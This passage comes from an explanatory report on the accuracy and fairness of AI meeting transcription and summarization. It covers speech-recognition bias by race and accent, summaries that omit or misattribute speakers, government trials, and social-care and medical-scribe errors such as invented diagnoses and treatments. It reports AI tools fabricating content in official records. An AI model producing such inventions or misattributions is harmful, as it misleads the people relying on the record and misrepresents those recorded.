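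OSynth's faithfulness scores have a similar gap. Porada and colleagues told the LLM judge to ignore speaker attribution because they measured it separately. A summary could therefore get full marks for faithfulness even if it assigned every task to the wrong person.

### Why word error rate says so little about names

Vendors and researchers usually report the accuracy of speech recognition as word error rate, which doesn't count mistakes in speaker labels. If the software transcribes all 40 words of the supplier conversation correctly but puts Tom's sentence under Dana's name, the word error rate is 0%. If it instead labels Tom's sentence correctly but drops "So" and "OK" from Dana's lines, the rate is 5%, even though the meaning hasn't changed.

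Names spoken aloud have very little effect on word error rate, because each is one word among thousands and mishearing "Devon" counts the same as mishearing "um". This is why the OSynth systems' word error rates barely changed between the first test and the last, while their assignee accuracy rose by 20 and 56 points.

To account for speakers, researchers use a stricter measure that compares each person's words separately. A word credited to the wrong speaker counts twice, as missing from one person and added to another. Tom's seven misplaced words would produce 14 errors, or 35%. Real products with similar scores on one measure can differ widely on the other. In Vispute and colleagues' tests without added noise, AssemblyAI and Deepgram had nearly identical word error rates, 31.9% and 31.7%. When the speaker also had to be right, AssemblyAI's error rate was 37.2% and Deepgram's was 55.1%.

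Research on a different problem suggests the same conclusion. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti and Smith, 2025) examines how well software can identify people by their use of language from a transcript alone. Transcription errors affected identification surprisingly little, and a transcript's accuracy was barely related to how well the software could identify the speaker from it.

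Even the stricter measure doesn't check names. It treats speaker labels as anonymous and matches them to people in whatever way produces the fewest errors. If the software separated all four voices perfectly but swapped Dana's and Tom's names throughout, both error rates would be 0%, even though the minutes would still wrongly assign the contract to Dana.

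## Who disappears from the record?

The AI-generated draft of the supplier meeting's minutes names only Dana and omits everything Mei and Luis said. People can disappear from a record because they never get to speak, because the speech recognizer garbles what they say, or because the summarizer leaves it out. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Who gets to speak

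Even perfect software records only what people say, and some people say little or, like the silent members of Shao's puzzle groups, nothing. This is partly habit. *Time is On My Side* (2025) studied 148 people who had taken part in several very lopsided two-person video chats, and found that they strongly tended to stay talkative or quiet when they changed partners.

Who disappears from the record depends partly on who runs the meeting. *Designing AI agents to improve virtual meeting inclusion*, a dissertation that drew partly on interviews, found that video platforms encourage leaders to control how meetings work, which gives them outsize influence over who faces barriers to taking part.

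Attempts to change this with software have had little success. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 68 people in 12 groups do a structured task over video. Seven of the groups had an automated "co-host" that prompted people to run the meeting more inclusively. Participants rated those meetings more highly, but the hosts and the people who talked too much explained away the software's criticism.

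The Persistent's *When AI is Listening, Women Speak More* reports a more hopeful finding from the notetaking company Read AI, which analyzed 159,870 meetings and concluded that women speak more when AI transcribes the meeting. Read AI stands to benefit from that result, and speaking more does not ensure that the minutes include what women said.

### Whose words come out wrong

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews through speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) recounts. The gap was just as large when both groups said the same phrases, so the researchers traced it to the part of the software that interprets sounds.

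Speech recognizers can also get grammar wrong. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes research showing that they misread or ignore the "be" that marks a habitual action in African American English. If somebody says "they be checking the invoices", meaning that they check them regularly, and the transcript has "they'll be checking the invoices", it records an established practice as a promise.

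*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four services on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest. These are its word error rates, in percent:

| Service | White | Black | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Apple | 14 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 16 | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 23 | 35 |

White speakers had the lowest error rate with every service, tied with Black speakers on IBM's. But Amazon's error rate for its worst-served group was lower than any of the other three services' rates for white speakers. Switching to a more accurate service could therefore help the worst-served speakers more than closing the gap within an inaccurate one. Even so, Amazon's error rate for ChicanX speakers was nearly double its rate for white speakers.

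Newer recognizers show the same pattern. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that anyone can download on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 2.8% of white speakers' words.

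Since 2020, the gap has shrunk from 16 percentage points to less than 6, but the error rate for Black speakers has gone from a little under twice the rate for white speakers to three times as high. The percentage points probably matter more for minutes, because they determine how many words the summarizer has to guess. The comparison favors the newer model, though, because it was tested on sentences read aloud, which are easier to transcribe than interviews, let alone meetings.

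### Accents, silence and invented words

Ginjala and colleagues also compared accents in a separate collection of recordings. Indian and African accents were the hardest for every model. Whisper large-v3, a version of OpenAI's free speech recognizer, got 19.0% of the words wrong in 511 Indian-accented recordings. That was worse than the smallest version they tested (17.6%), and about half of the errors were words the speaker hadn't said.

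Most of these additions were repeated phrases or harmless function words, but 9.3% changed the meaning. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", which Whisper transcribed as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The second sentence would not seem odd in a meeting, and a summarizer might well take it for a decision.

Koenecke and colleagues had already published a study of invented text in Whisper's transcripts in 2024. The problem isn't inevitable, since the five models Ginjala and colleagues tested that have a full language model built in added far fewer words than Whisper did to the same recordings.

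Silence can make the problem worse. When the researchers inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording itself, the smallest Whisper model's error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its earlier level, while the rate for Canadian accents hardly changed. People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, may pause for a long time while looking for a word, so they could be at similar risk, though the study used artificial pauses and speakers who were reading.

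Noise can also widen the gap in error rates between accents, so testing only on clean recordings can understate it. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest differences on clean recordings, but with moderate background noise, its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%.

People who speak English as a second language face a related problem. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which Whisper was less accurate for non-native speech. When Ginjala and colleagues grouped speakers by first language, Whisper's error rate was up to 15 times as high for the worst-served group as for the best-served one. For the newer models, it was up to 5.4 times as high.

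### Stuttering and broken-off words

A transcript of someone who stutters can include every repetition, which a speech therapist may want, or only the words the person meant to say, which a secretary wants. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 speech recognizers both ways on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 was best at transcribing the intended words, with an error rate of 13.9%, followed by Whisper large-v3 at 16.1%. The other nine ranged from about 24% to 73%. The model that best reproduced every repetition ranked only fifth on intended words, so a buyer needs to know which kind of accuracy a vendor is quoting.

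The study had no fluent speakers for comparison, but the errors are easy to recognize as effects of stuttering. When one speaker repeated part of a word in "just kind of bureaucratic stuff", the best model produced "just kind of your bureaucratic self". Another speaker's "as long as I was in the workforce" became "long-standing the workforce".

Some hesitations cause more transcription errors than others. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) examined five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The recognizer correctly transcribed 93% of filled pauses ("uh" and "um") but only 30% to 56% of word-level disfluencies. The speaker who hesitated most had a roughly average number of errors, because most of his hesitations were "uh" and "um". A secretary therefore can't tell whose words need checking just from how often each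 person hesitates.

### How an average hides one speaker

Suppose that Luis speaks 8% of the words in a long meeting, and the recognizer gets 35% of his words wrong but only 5% of everybody else's. The word error rate for the whole meeting is:

> 0.08 × 35% + 0.92 × 5% = 7.4%

More than a third of Luis's words are wrong, although the transcript looks good overall. Anyone checking a notetaker for fairness would have to calculate each person's error rate separately.

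None of these studies tested how these errors affect summaries, so it is uncertain how much they distort minutes. Language models can correct many transcript errors, which may undo some of the damage, but they rely on the surrounding talk to do it. A model has several chances to get a delivery date right if five people discuss it, but only one chance with an objection that one person makes once.

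### What the summarizer leaves out

Concern about unequal summaries predates current language models. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) argued that underrepresenting a social group's tweets in a summary can severely suppress that group's opinions. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines two possible standards. Ratio fairness means each group's share of the summary matches its share of the source, while equal fairness means every group gets an equal share of the summary, however much it contributed.

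Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, compared shares in this way for 2,500 real customer service calls, each summarized by 20 models. They split every summary into short claims, traced each claim to the turns it came from, and measured the gap between the transcript and the summary:

> Gap = ½ × Σ |share of the transcript − share of the summary|

The sum is over the speakers. A gap of 0 means that the shares match, and the average was 0.148. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues count this among the features the models preserved best, and the gap was small compared with those for most of the other 14 features they measured. It is still large enough to matter. If a customer and an agent each took half the turns, a gap of 0.148 would mean that one of them got about 65% of the summary and the other 35%.

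The models almost never left a speaker out completely, but including everyone is easier with two people than with eight. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested larger groups by having five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then read only the summary and listed the points attributed to each speaker, which the researchers compared with what that person had said.

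They use an invented debate about office spending to explain why they measured summaries speaker by speaker. John supports buying more doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. A standard measure that compares the whole summary with the whole debate gave a faithful summary 0.79, one that omitted Ringo 0.71, and a legitimate paraphrase only 0.62. When they measured speaker by speaker, the summary that omitted Ringo scored 0.51, below both the paraphrase at 0.56 and the faithful summary at 0.77.

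In the real debates, the summaries were least faithful to people who spoke in the middle. The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left many of them out entirely. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favored early speakers, and the effect was much weaker with GPT-5. The summaries were also less faithful to speakers of languages with less material online, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, perhaps because the translations had already lost some of what was said. The Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties, mainly by leaving out less of what their members said.

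Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to the bias against the middle. Summarizing each speech separately, under headings such as position and proposal, and then combining the results did reduce it. A notetaker could do something similar, though a meeting is harder to divide up than a debate made of prepared speeches. For example, Luis's doubt about price makes sense only next to Dana's question.

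More specific instructions may work better. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a prompt that targeted the distortions they had found, and all nine models they tried it on left out less. Most of the summaries also got longer, and an LLM judge scored them lower than before, so a team that chose its prompt by the judge's scores would have rejected the fairer one.

### Views that few people hold

A summary can mention everyone and still lose an unpopular opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. The researchers had 18 models summarize the opinions, then used a model trained on human ratings to score how well each summary represented each person.

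Every model represented the self-described minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. This suggests the effect is small but probably real, although the scoring model agreed only moderately with people.

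The two methods identified mostly different people. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote things like "I'm not sure", and the researchers suspect that summarizers leave out such statements because they sound less confident. Many hesitant remarks in meetings could disappear from the minutes for the same reason. Unlike a summary of 1,000 opinions, however, a summary of four people's views of a supplier doesn't have to drop most of them.

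Even when minutes include a minority view, readers may not understand how many people hold it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of social media in which AI summaries led readers to see polarized threads as balanced. In minutes, "some members raised concerns about price" could describe Luis alone or half the board, so giving the number would be more useful.

Models may also treat people differently according to who they seem to be. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that summaries of life-story interviews emphasized work for Black women and leisure for white women. Ramnath and colleagues included bias about a speaker's identity in their list of errors but found no cases, which isn't surprising because they studied chats between one person and an AI assistant. Both results provide only limited evidence about meetings.

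### Do dominant speakers get too much credit?

No study appears to have tested whether AI-generated minutes of real workplace meetings favor the boss. Many people would expect them to, and the claim is plausible.

There is good reason to suspect that AI summaries give the chair too much credit. The chair usually opens and closes each topic, and several of the models Cunningham and colleagues tested favored the beginning or end of a debate. Chairs also restate what others have said in words that are easy to copy into a list of decisions. If Mei argues for a security review and Dana, the chair, says "Right, so we need a security review", the summary may well credit Dana.

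But a summarizer could also give people who talk a lot a smaller share of the minutes than they had of the conversation. The chair's ten-minute explanation may shrink to a single sentence, while a colleague's one-line offer becomes an action item.

Researchers could test the effect of rank by giving a model the same transcript twice, swapping the speakers' names and job titles the second time, and counting whose statements it kept. To learn whether dominating the discussion matters, they would also need real meetings in which some people spoke for much longer than others.

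Some participants may try to get more than their share of the minutes. In *AI Summarization Optimization* (Schneier on Security, November 2025), Bruce Schneier and Gadi Evron argue that people will learn to speak for the AI notetaker. They might say "the key takeaway is", repeat their points, and speak early or when the topic changes. The essay doesn't measure whether this works in meetings. One reader who had taken minutes at faculty meetings for years commented that they had long done something similar openly, stating the takeaway at the end of each item. Doing it openly lets colleagues object, because they know the sentence is meant for the minutes.

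### A representation ratio

An organization could check its own notetaker with a simple calculation for each person:

> Representation ratio = share of attributed statements ÷ share of words spoken

A ratio above 1 means that a person has a larger share of the record than of the conversation. Suppose that, over several meetings, the supplier team's summaries contain 50 statements attributed to somebody. All the figures here are invented:

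| Person | Share of words | Attributed statements | Share of statements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50% | 35 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Tom | 24% | 9 | 18% | 0.75 |
| Mei | 18% | 5 | 10% | 0.56 |
| Luis | 8% | 1 | 2% | 0.25 |

Relative to how much each spoke, Dana appears in the record more than five times as often as Luis. For the same figures, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues' formula gives a gap of 0.20, which measures how much of the record has shifted but doesn't identify whose share shrank.

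The calculation needs data from more than one meeting. In a single summary with ten attributed statements, attributing one statement to Luis instead of none raises his ratio from 0 to 1.25.

The measure also needs an accurate word count. If the recognizer drops half of what Luis says, his share of the transcript falls to about 4% and his ratio appears to rise from 0.25 to 0.48, so the summary seems fairer to him because more of his words are missing from the transcript. Someone who never gets to speak has no ratio, so the measure can't detect inequality that existed before the software was involved.

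A ratio of 1 isn't always the right target either. Mei's condition takes up only six of the 40 words in the original supplier exchange, or 15%, but it determines whether Tom can sign the contract. A short objection can deserve more space than ten minutes of talk, and a chair who spends half the meeting reading out reports may deserve very little. Equal fairness is no better as a rule, because it would give Luis a quarter of the statements even if he had said nothing that belonged in the minutes. The ratio is most useful for deciding when to check for particular omissions. If Luis's ratio stays near 0.25 for months, somebody should compare what he said with what the summaries kept.

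### Minutes without names

One response is to leave names out of the minutes, in the style Jurassic Parliament describes. Minutes without names can't credit one person with another's idea, and they stop people from competing for space in the record.

This solves only part of the problem. "The team decided to switch supplier in March" contains no names but still omits Mei's condition. Removing names can make such omissions harder to spot, because readers can no longer see that every point came from the same two people. A vendor could still check for omissions without printing names, by tracing each statement to its speaker as Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did.

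Minutes need to keep some names besides those of assignees, movers and seconders. If Luis votes against a contract that later goes badly, he can't use minutes that record only "the motion carried" to show that he opposed it. If Mei tells a board that her brother works for the supplier and then leaves the room for the vote, the minutes need to name her, because "a member declared an interest" wouldn't show whether the right person stayed out of the decision.

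## What do workplace trials show?

Benchmarks test summaries of meetings that researchers chose, and the people who check the summaries usually weren't at those meetings. Workplace trials can show what happens when staff record their own meetings and rely on the summaries. Governments and companies have run several large trials, mostly with Microsoft's Copilot or with Minute, a notetaker that the British government built for public servants. These trials have produced plenty of evidence that people like the tools and believe they save time, but very little on whether the summaries were accurate.

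### Time saved, by users' own estimates

The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff a Copilot license for the last three months of 2024. About 70% had volunteered, and the department chose the other 30% at random to make the group more typical of its staff. Everyone in both groups got a license, so this wasn't a randomized trial. Most of the figures in the department's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) come from diaries in which staff listed what they had used Copilot for during one week. The evaluators analyzed 300 diaries, of which only 18%, or about 54, came from the randomly chosen staff.

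Transcribing or summarizing a meeting was the most common use, with 234 of the 1,424 entries. For each task, staff estimated how long it had taken and how long it would have taken without Copilot. The average saving for meetings was 1.2 hours. This fell to 0.7 hours when the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss if the person hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

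Most of that reduction came from tasks people wouldn't otherwise have done. A fair number of the summaries were evidently of meetings the user would not have written up. These summaries lower the calculated time saved, though they may be some of the most useful ones Copilot produced.

The department was also one of 12 organizations in a larger trial with 20,000 government employees over the same three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports as its main finding that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure is based on participants' own estimates, not on timed work. In a survey near the end of the trial, they picked a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The figure covers all use of Copilot, not only meetings.

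About 36% of the license holders answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all license holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. Eighty-two percent of those who answered said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

The survey didn't measure accuracy. Some respondents wrote that they worried about incorrect information, and policy teams reported that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources containing contrasting opinions. The transcript of almost any meeting that needs minutes would contain both.

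Minute's results are of the same kind. Its developer, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, tested it in 2025 with more than 400 users in 22 councils. In the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, some users say it halved their notetaking time, and one council estimates it cut the time spent recapping some meetings by up to 90%. Councils rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

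The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's web page about its *Minute* tool reports that, in early tests in central government, the tool cut the time needed to complete the minutes of a one-hour meeting by an hour. In September 2026, the page still listed the full analysis as "forthcoming".

### Did anyone count the errors?

Neither the Local Government Association's report nor the Incubator's page gives an error rate for Minute. A council could learn from them that transcribing a meeting costs 50 pence, but not how often the software gets a decision wrong. The report is mainly about how the councils helped one another prepare for the pilot. It mentions that many have since completed their own evaluations, some of which may have checked accuracy.

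West Berkshire Council used Minute for something close to formal minutes. *It only takes a minute* (Rumens, 2025) describes a template for planning committees, the groups of councillors who decide applications to build. Minute transcribes the video of the meeting, labels the speakers, uses the agenda to predict where each item begins, and drafts the minutes item by item. An officer then corrects the draft, by hand or with more help from AI, before the council publishes it.

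Rumens gives no accuracy figures, though the council could have produced some from the video, the machine's draft and the officer's final version. Comparing the draft with the final version would show what the officer changed, and checking the final versions for a few meetings against the video would show what the officer missed.

The Department for Business and Trade did ask people in its diary whether they had encountered "any false or misleading information presented as fact" since getting Copilot. Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% weren't sure. Most of the others didn't answer. The question covered everything Copilot wrote, including emails and reports, so the 22% isn't an error rate for meeting summaries. It also includes only people who noticed an error, and someone whose summary had left out a decision could truthfully answer no.

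A rough calculation suggests that people missed many errors. Respondents averaged 0.78 meeting summaries each in the diary week, so someone who had held a license for six weeks would have seen about five. Suppose one summary in five contained a claim the meeting didn't support, which is a believable rate for GPT-5, a newer model than any available to Copilot in 2024. About two-thirds of these people would then have received at least one such summary (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). The true share is probably lower, because some people summarized many meetings and others none. Many of the errors would also have been too small for anyone to call false information. Even so, 22% looks low for a figure that covers all of Copilot's output.

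People also recorded in the diary how long they had spent checking Copilot's work, compared with doing the task without it. For meeting summaries, they spent less time in 48% of cases, about the same in 18% and more in 11%. In 9%, they either hadn't checked or said the two weren't comparable. The diaries can't show whether people spent less time on checks because the drafts were good or because they trusted them too readily. In interviews, some staff said they might not review an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it.

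Because self-reports can be wrong, the evaluators also watched 11 people do short work tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares these tests with the time savings reported in the diaries. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Task | Hours saved, per diaries | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
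|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 0.8 | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Data analysis | 0.6 | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | 0 | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarizing meetings | 0.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Each group had only two or three people, so the scores are weak evidence on their own. But the diaries needed checking, because people reported in them that Copilot saved more than half an hour on data analysis, while those who used it in the test were slower and less accurate.

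The evaluators did not check meeting summaries this way. They wrote that the summaries "could not feasibly be assessed" by this method, perhaps because each session lasted only an hour, though a ten-minute recording of a scripted meeting would have fit. They had Copilot transcribe their own interviews, but a person also took detailed notes, and the evaluators started their analysis from those notes.

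The government plans to test Minute's successor more thoroughly. *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (July 2026), from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, describes a tool that will initially draft case notes for housing officers. The ministry promises continuous automated tests of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias, and says that an officer will review everything before it enters a case record. It wants about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year.

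This is better than asking people whether they are satisfied, but the plan doesn't say what score the software has to reach or whether the ministry will publish the results. The measures it names for the first trial are the time officers spend on case notes and the size of their backlogs. The ministry also wants the automated tests to replace periodic manual reviews, so the checking will depend heavily on how well software can judge a summary.

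### What social workers caught

Interviews can reveal errors that a satisfaction score wouldn't show, though they can't establish how often errors occur. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) presents a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used AI transcription tools.

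Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, gave details in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar for people who work in children's care. One social worker received a record describing somebody as showing symptoms of suicidal ideation, although nobody had mentioned anything like that in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the description before the record reached the authority's system.

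Others found the wrong people's names in their records. Some records described the weather or a family's pets at length when the social worker wanted them to cover a child's distress at the parents' arguments.

The social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked the text. Some skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the system. Others went through it line by line, and a few took so long that they saved no time. No interviewee thought that AI errors were getting into their own records, but some believed they had seen such errors in colleagues' work, so at least some of that confidence must be misplaced.

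This makes the time savings from other trials hard to interpret. If one person checks a summary for two minutes and another for an hour, they may report very different savings from the same software, and the person who reports the larger saving may have the less accurate record. A trial would need to measure both checking time and the errors left afterward to show whether the saving was worthwhile.

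Public approval also depends on the uncertain step of having a person check the AI's summary. In an experiment that Jed Meers of the University of York presented at the webinar, 1,127 carers read about a fictional assessment of somebody's care needs. According to the slides published by CELCIS, each carer read one of three versions, chosen at random. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool wrote a summary, which the social worker either checked or, as far as the reader could tell, didn't.

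Carers rated the unchecked AI summary much lower on nearly everything. The checked summary scored higher than the manual notes on transparency and on giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the client as a person. So people accept AI notes if they hear that a social worker has checked them, though such a check could take two minutes or two hours.

Bruff said authorities know so little about error rates because many bought the tools to cope with tight budgets and staff shortages, and so evaluated them mainly for efficiency. A few with better resources looked at other things in depth. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, the institute's report calls current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Parker says authorities have no detailed information on how the tools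 compare for accuracy or bias, even though 85 of them were using a single product in 2025.

### Ontario tests 20 medical scribes

A Canadian buyer did run a test of accuracy, for medical scribes. Before Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved any for doctors to buy, it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 systems that won approval, all of which had made mistakes:

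- Nine invented information or steps in the treatment plan, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody in the recordings had mentioned.
- Twelve named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two consultations.

These figures count the systems that made each error at least once, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. The test conditions were generous, though. The vendors made the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have processed the recordings several times and submitted the best version, although they had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the text.

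Supply Ontario approved these systems despite the errors because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, and a vendor could score zero for it and still be approved. A presence in Ontario was worth 30%.

Will Falk, a consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He is probably right that they have improved. The test must predate April 2025, when the approved list came into use, and language models have become much better at summarizing since then. But nobody can tell from the old results how many of the 20 would still get the drug wrong. Supply Ontario could find out by sending out two new recordings.

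Ontario's results wouldn't apply directly to meeting minutes in any case. A consultation usually involves two people with distinct roles, and if the doctor prescribes a drug, the decision is clear. Software summarizing a committee meeting has to tell more voices apart and work out whether the others accepted what one of them proposed. The Ontario test therefore provides no evidence about the errors most specific to groups, such as reporting a proposal as a decision.

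In other respects, consultations may be harder than meetings. Drug names are difficult for speech recognizers, and software may invent content to fill the standard sections of a medical note, which could explain the invented finding "no masses found" in Ontario. But correcting a note is simpler, because the doctor who made the decision can do it alone, whereas one committee member who remembers the meeting differently may be wrong.

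The invented blood tests are the closest parallel to errors in minutes, since they resemble action items that nobody agreed to. The method would transfer easily to meetings. A council could script a short meeting with two decisions, one rejected proposal and one condition, have staff act it out, and send the recording to every interested vendor.

### Meetings didn't get shorter

Most of these trials had no comparable group of workers without the software. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, an experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 large firms. Copilot licenses were assigned at random, and Microsoft's logs recorded what both groups did, so the results don't depend on anyone's estimate of time saved.

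Workers used Copilot mostly in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, but they spent no less time in meetings. Those without licenses averaged 249 minutes a week, and those with licenses spent about two minutes more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Workers with Copilot licenses arrived late to meetings and left early slightly more often. Without Copilot, people joined 1.71 scheduled meetings a week at least five minutes late and left 1.72 at least ten minutes early. Using Copilot raised these numbers by 0.12 and 0.11, or roughly one extra late arrival and one extra early exit every two months.

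Even that small effect may not be real. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) later analyzed a larger group of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Time in meetings again didn't change significantly, and the increase in late arrivals and early exits was no longer statistically significant for regular users.

Newer trials could look at whether people leave meetings early, because those who do depend on the summary for the part they can't check. In this experiment, the median worker with a license had only one close colleague who also had one. A team in which everybody expects a summary might behave differently.

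The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, deliberately didn't look at the content of anyone's work, so their data can show that a person left a meeting early, but not whether the summary gave that person accurate information.

### Better than the notes people would have taken?

Users have a good answer to much of this criticism, which is that the alternative is rarely a skilled minute-taker. As the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence points out, the public sector can't send one to every meeting, so somebody has to take part and write notes at the same time. Those notes may be hurried, and many meetings produce none at all. An AI summary with one wrong claim in twenty could easily be an improvement.

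People describe substantial benefits. A civil servant with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade's evaluators that meetings had required constant, tiring concentration. With Copilot, they could take a sip of water without worrying about what they had missed. Some of the social workers Bruff's team interviewed were keeping normal working hours for the first time in years.

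Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that writing notes by hand had taken up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. Staff in his first pilot saved up to nine hours a week. He also said the records had become more detailed and accurate, though he gave no measurements.

One advantage of hurried notes is that their gaps are usually obvious, particularly to the person who wrote them, whereas an AI summary looks finished even when it omits a decision.

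In the supervision sessions Morgan describes, a social worker and a supervisor used to stop the conversation whenever they agreed on an action, so that one of them could write it down. These pauses gave both people a chance to say what they thought they had agreed, though Morgan counts them as lost time, and mostly they probably were. If software takes the notes, they may not discover a misunderstanding until one of them reads the summary, if then.

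None of the trials described here directly compares software's notes with a person's, so they can't show which keeps the better record. The Department for Business and Trade compared work done with and without Copilot but left out meetings. Ontario's auditor doesn't mention any doctor-written notes of the two simulated consultations to compare with the AI scribes' notes. In November 2025, Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* still listed how automated transcription compares with human transcription as a question to answer. Parker thinks that AI tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker.

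Medicine may be the first field to get an answer. Researchers at the University of Oxford plan to watch how practices use AI scribes, then compare the scribes' notes with notes written by family doctors.

A fair comparison would need at least three records of the same meeting: a clerk's minutes, the software's draft, and that draft after an officer had spent a normal amount of time correcting it. People could then check each record against the recording and count the wrong and missing decisions. For workplaces that can't spare a clerk, a busy participant's notes would be a more relevant comparison than a clerk's minutes.

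## Can software catch the errors?

Checking a whole draft against the recording may take a person longer than the meeting did, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. Software has become good at detecting repetition and clumsy language but is worse at detecting invented content. The transcript itself may not show whether the group decided what the draft says it did, which is the most important thing to check in minutes.

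### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic scores compare a machine's summary with one that a person wrote of the same meeting. The best known is ROUGE-1:

> ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the machine's summary + words in the person's summary)

Suppose a person summed up the supplier meeting as "The team will switch supplier in March if the security review clears." Three possible machine versions would score as follows:

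| Machine's version | Matches the person's summary in meaning? | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The team will not switch supplier in March if the security review clears. | No | 0.96 |
| The team will switch supplier in March. | No | 0.74 |
| Provided the new vendor passes its security check, the group moves over in March. | Yes | 0.38 |

The version that reverses the meaning scores highest because it adds only one word. The accurate version comes last because it uses different words.

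Newer scores are designed to avoid this problem. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning, and QuestEval generates questions from one text and looks for the answers in another. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such scores detect errors in meeting summaries. Four graduate students marked the errors in 175 summaries of 35 meetings. The paper compared these marks with the automatic scores for the 35 summaries written by one older model. In about a third of the combinations of score and error type, the score either didn't react to the error or went up.

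ROUGE-1 tended to fall when a summary left out important information, with a correlation of −0.40, where −1 would mean that the score tracked the error perfectly. It barely changed with wrong names and references (−0.07) or hallucination (0.05). Two other scores, QuestEval and the word-overlap measure BLEU, rose as hallucinations got worse. That may be a fluke, since the researchers calculated 80 correlations with severity from only 35 summaries, and about four would look significant by chance. Even so, none of the scores reliably fell when a summary contained invented material. Word-overlap scores also need a human-written summary for comparison, which a new meeting doesn't have.

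### Checking one claim at a time

A language model can instead check each atomic fact directly against the transcript, as Zhou and colleagues did for their faithfulness scores. This more direct method needs no human-written summary. It should also catch "Dana will handle the contract", as long as the transcript attributes the offer to Tom.

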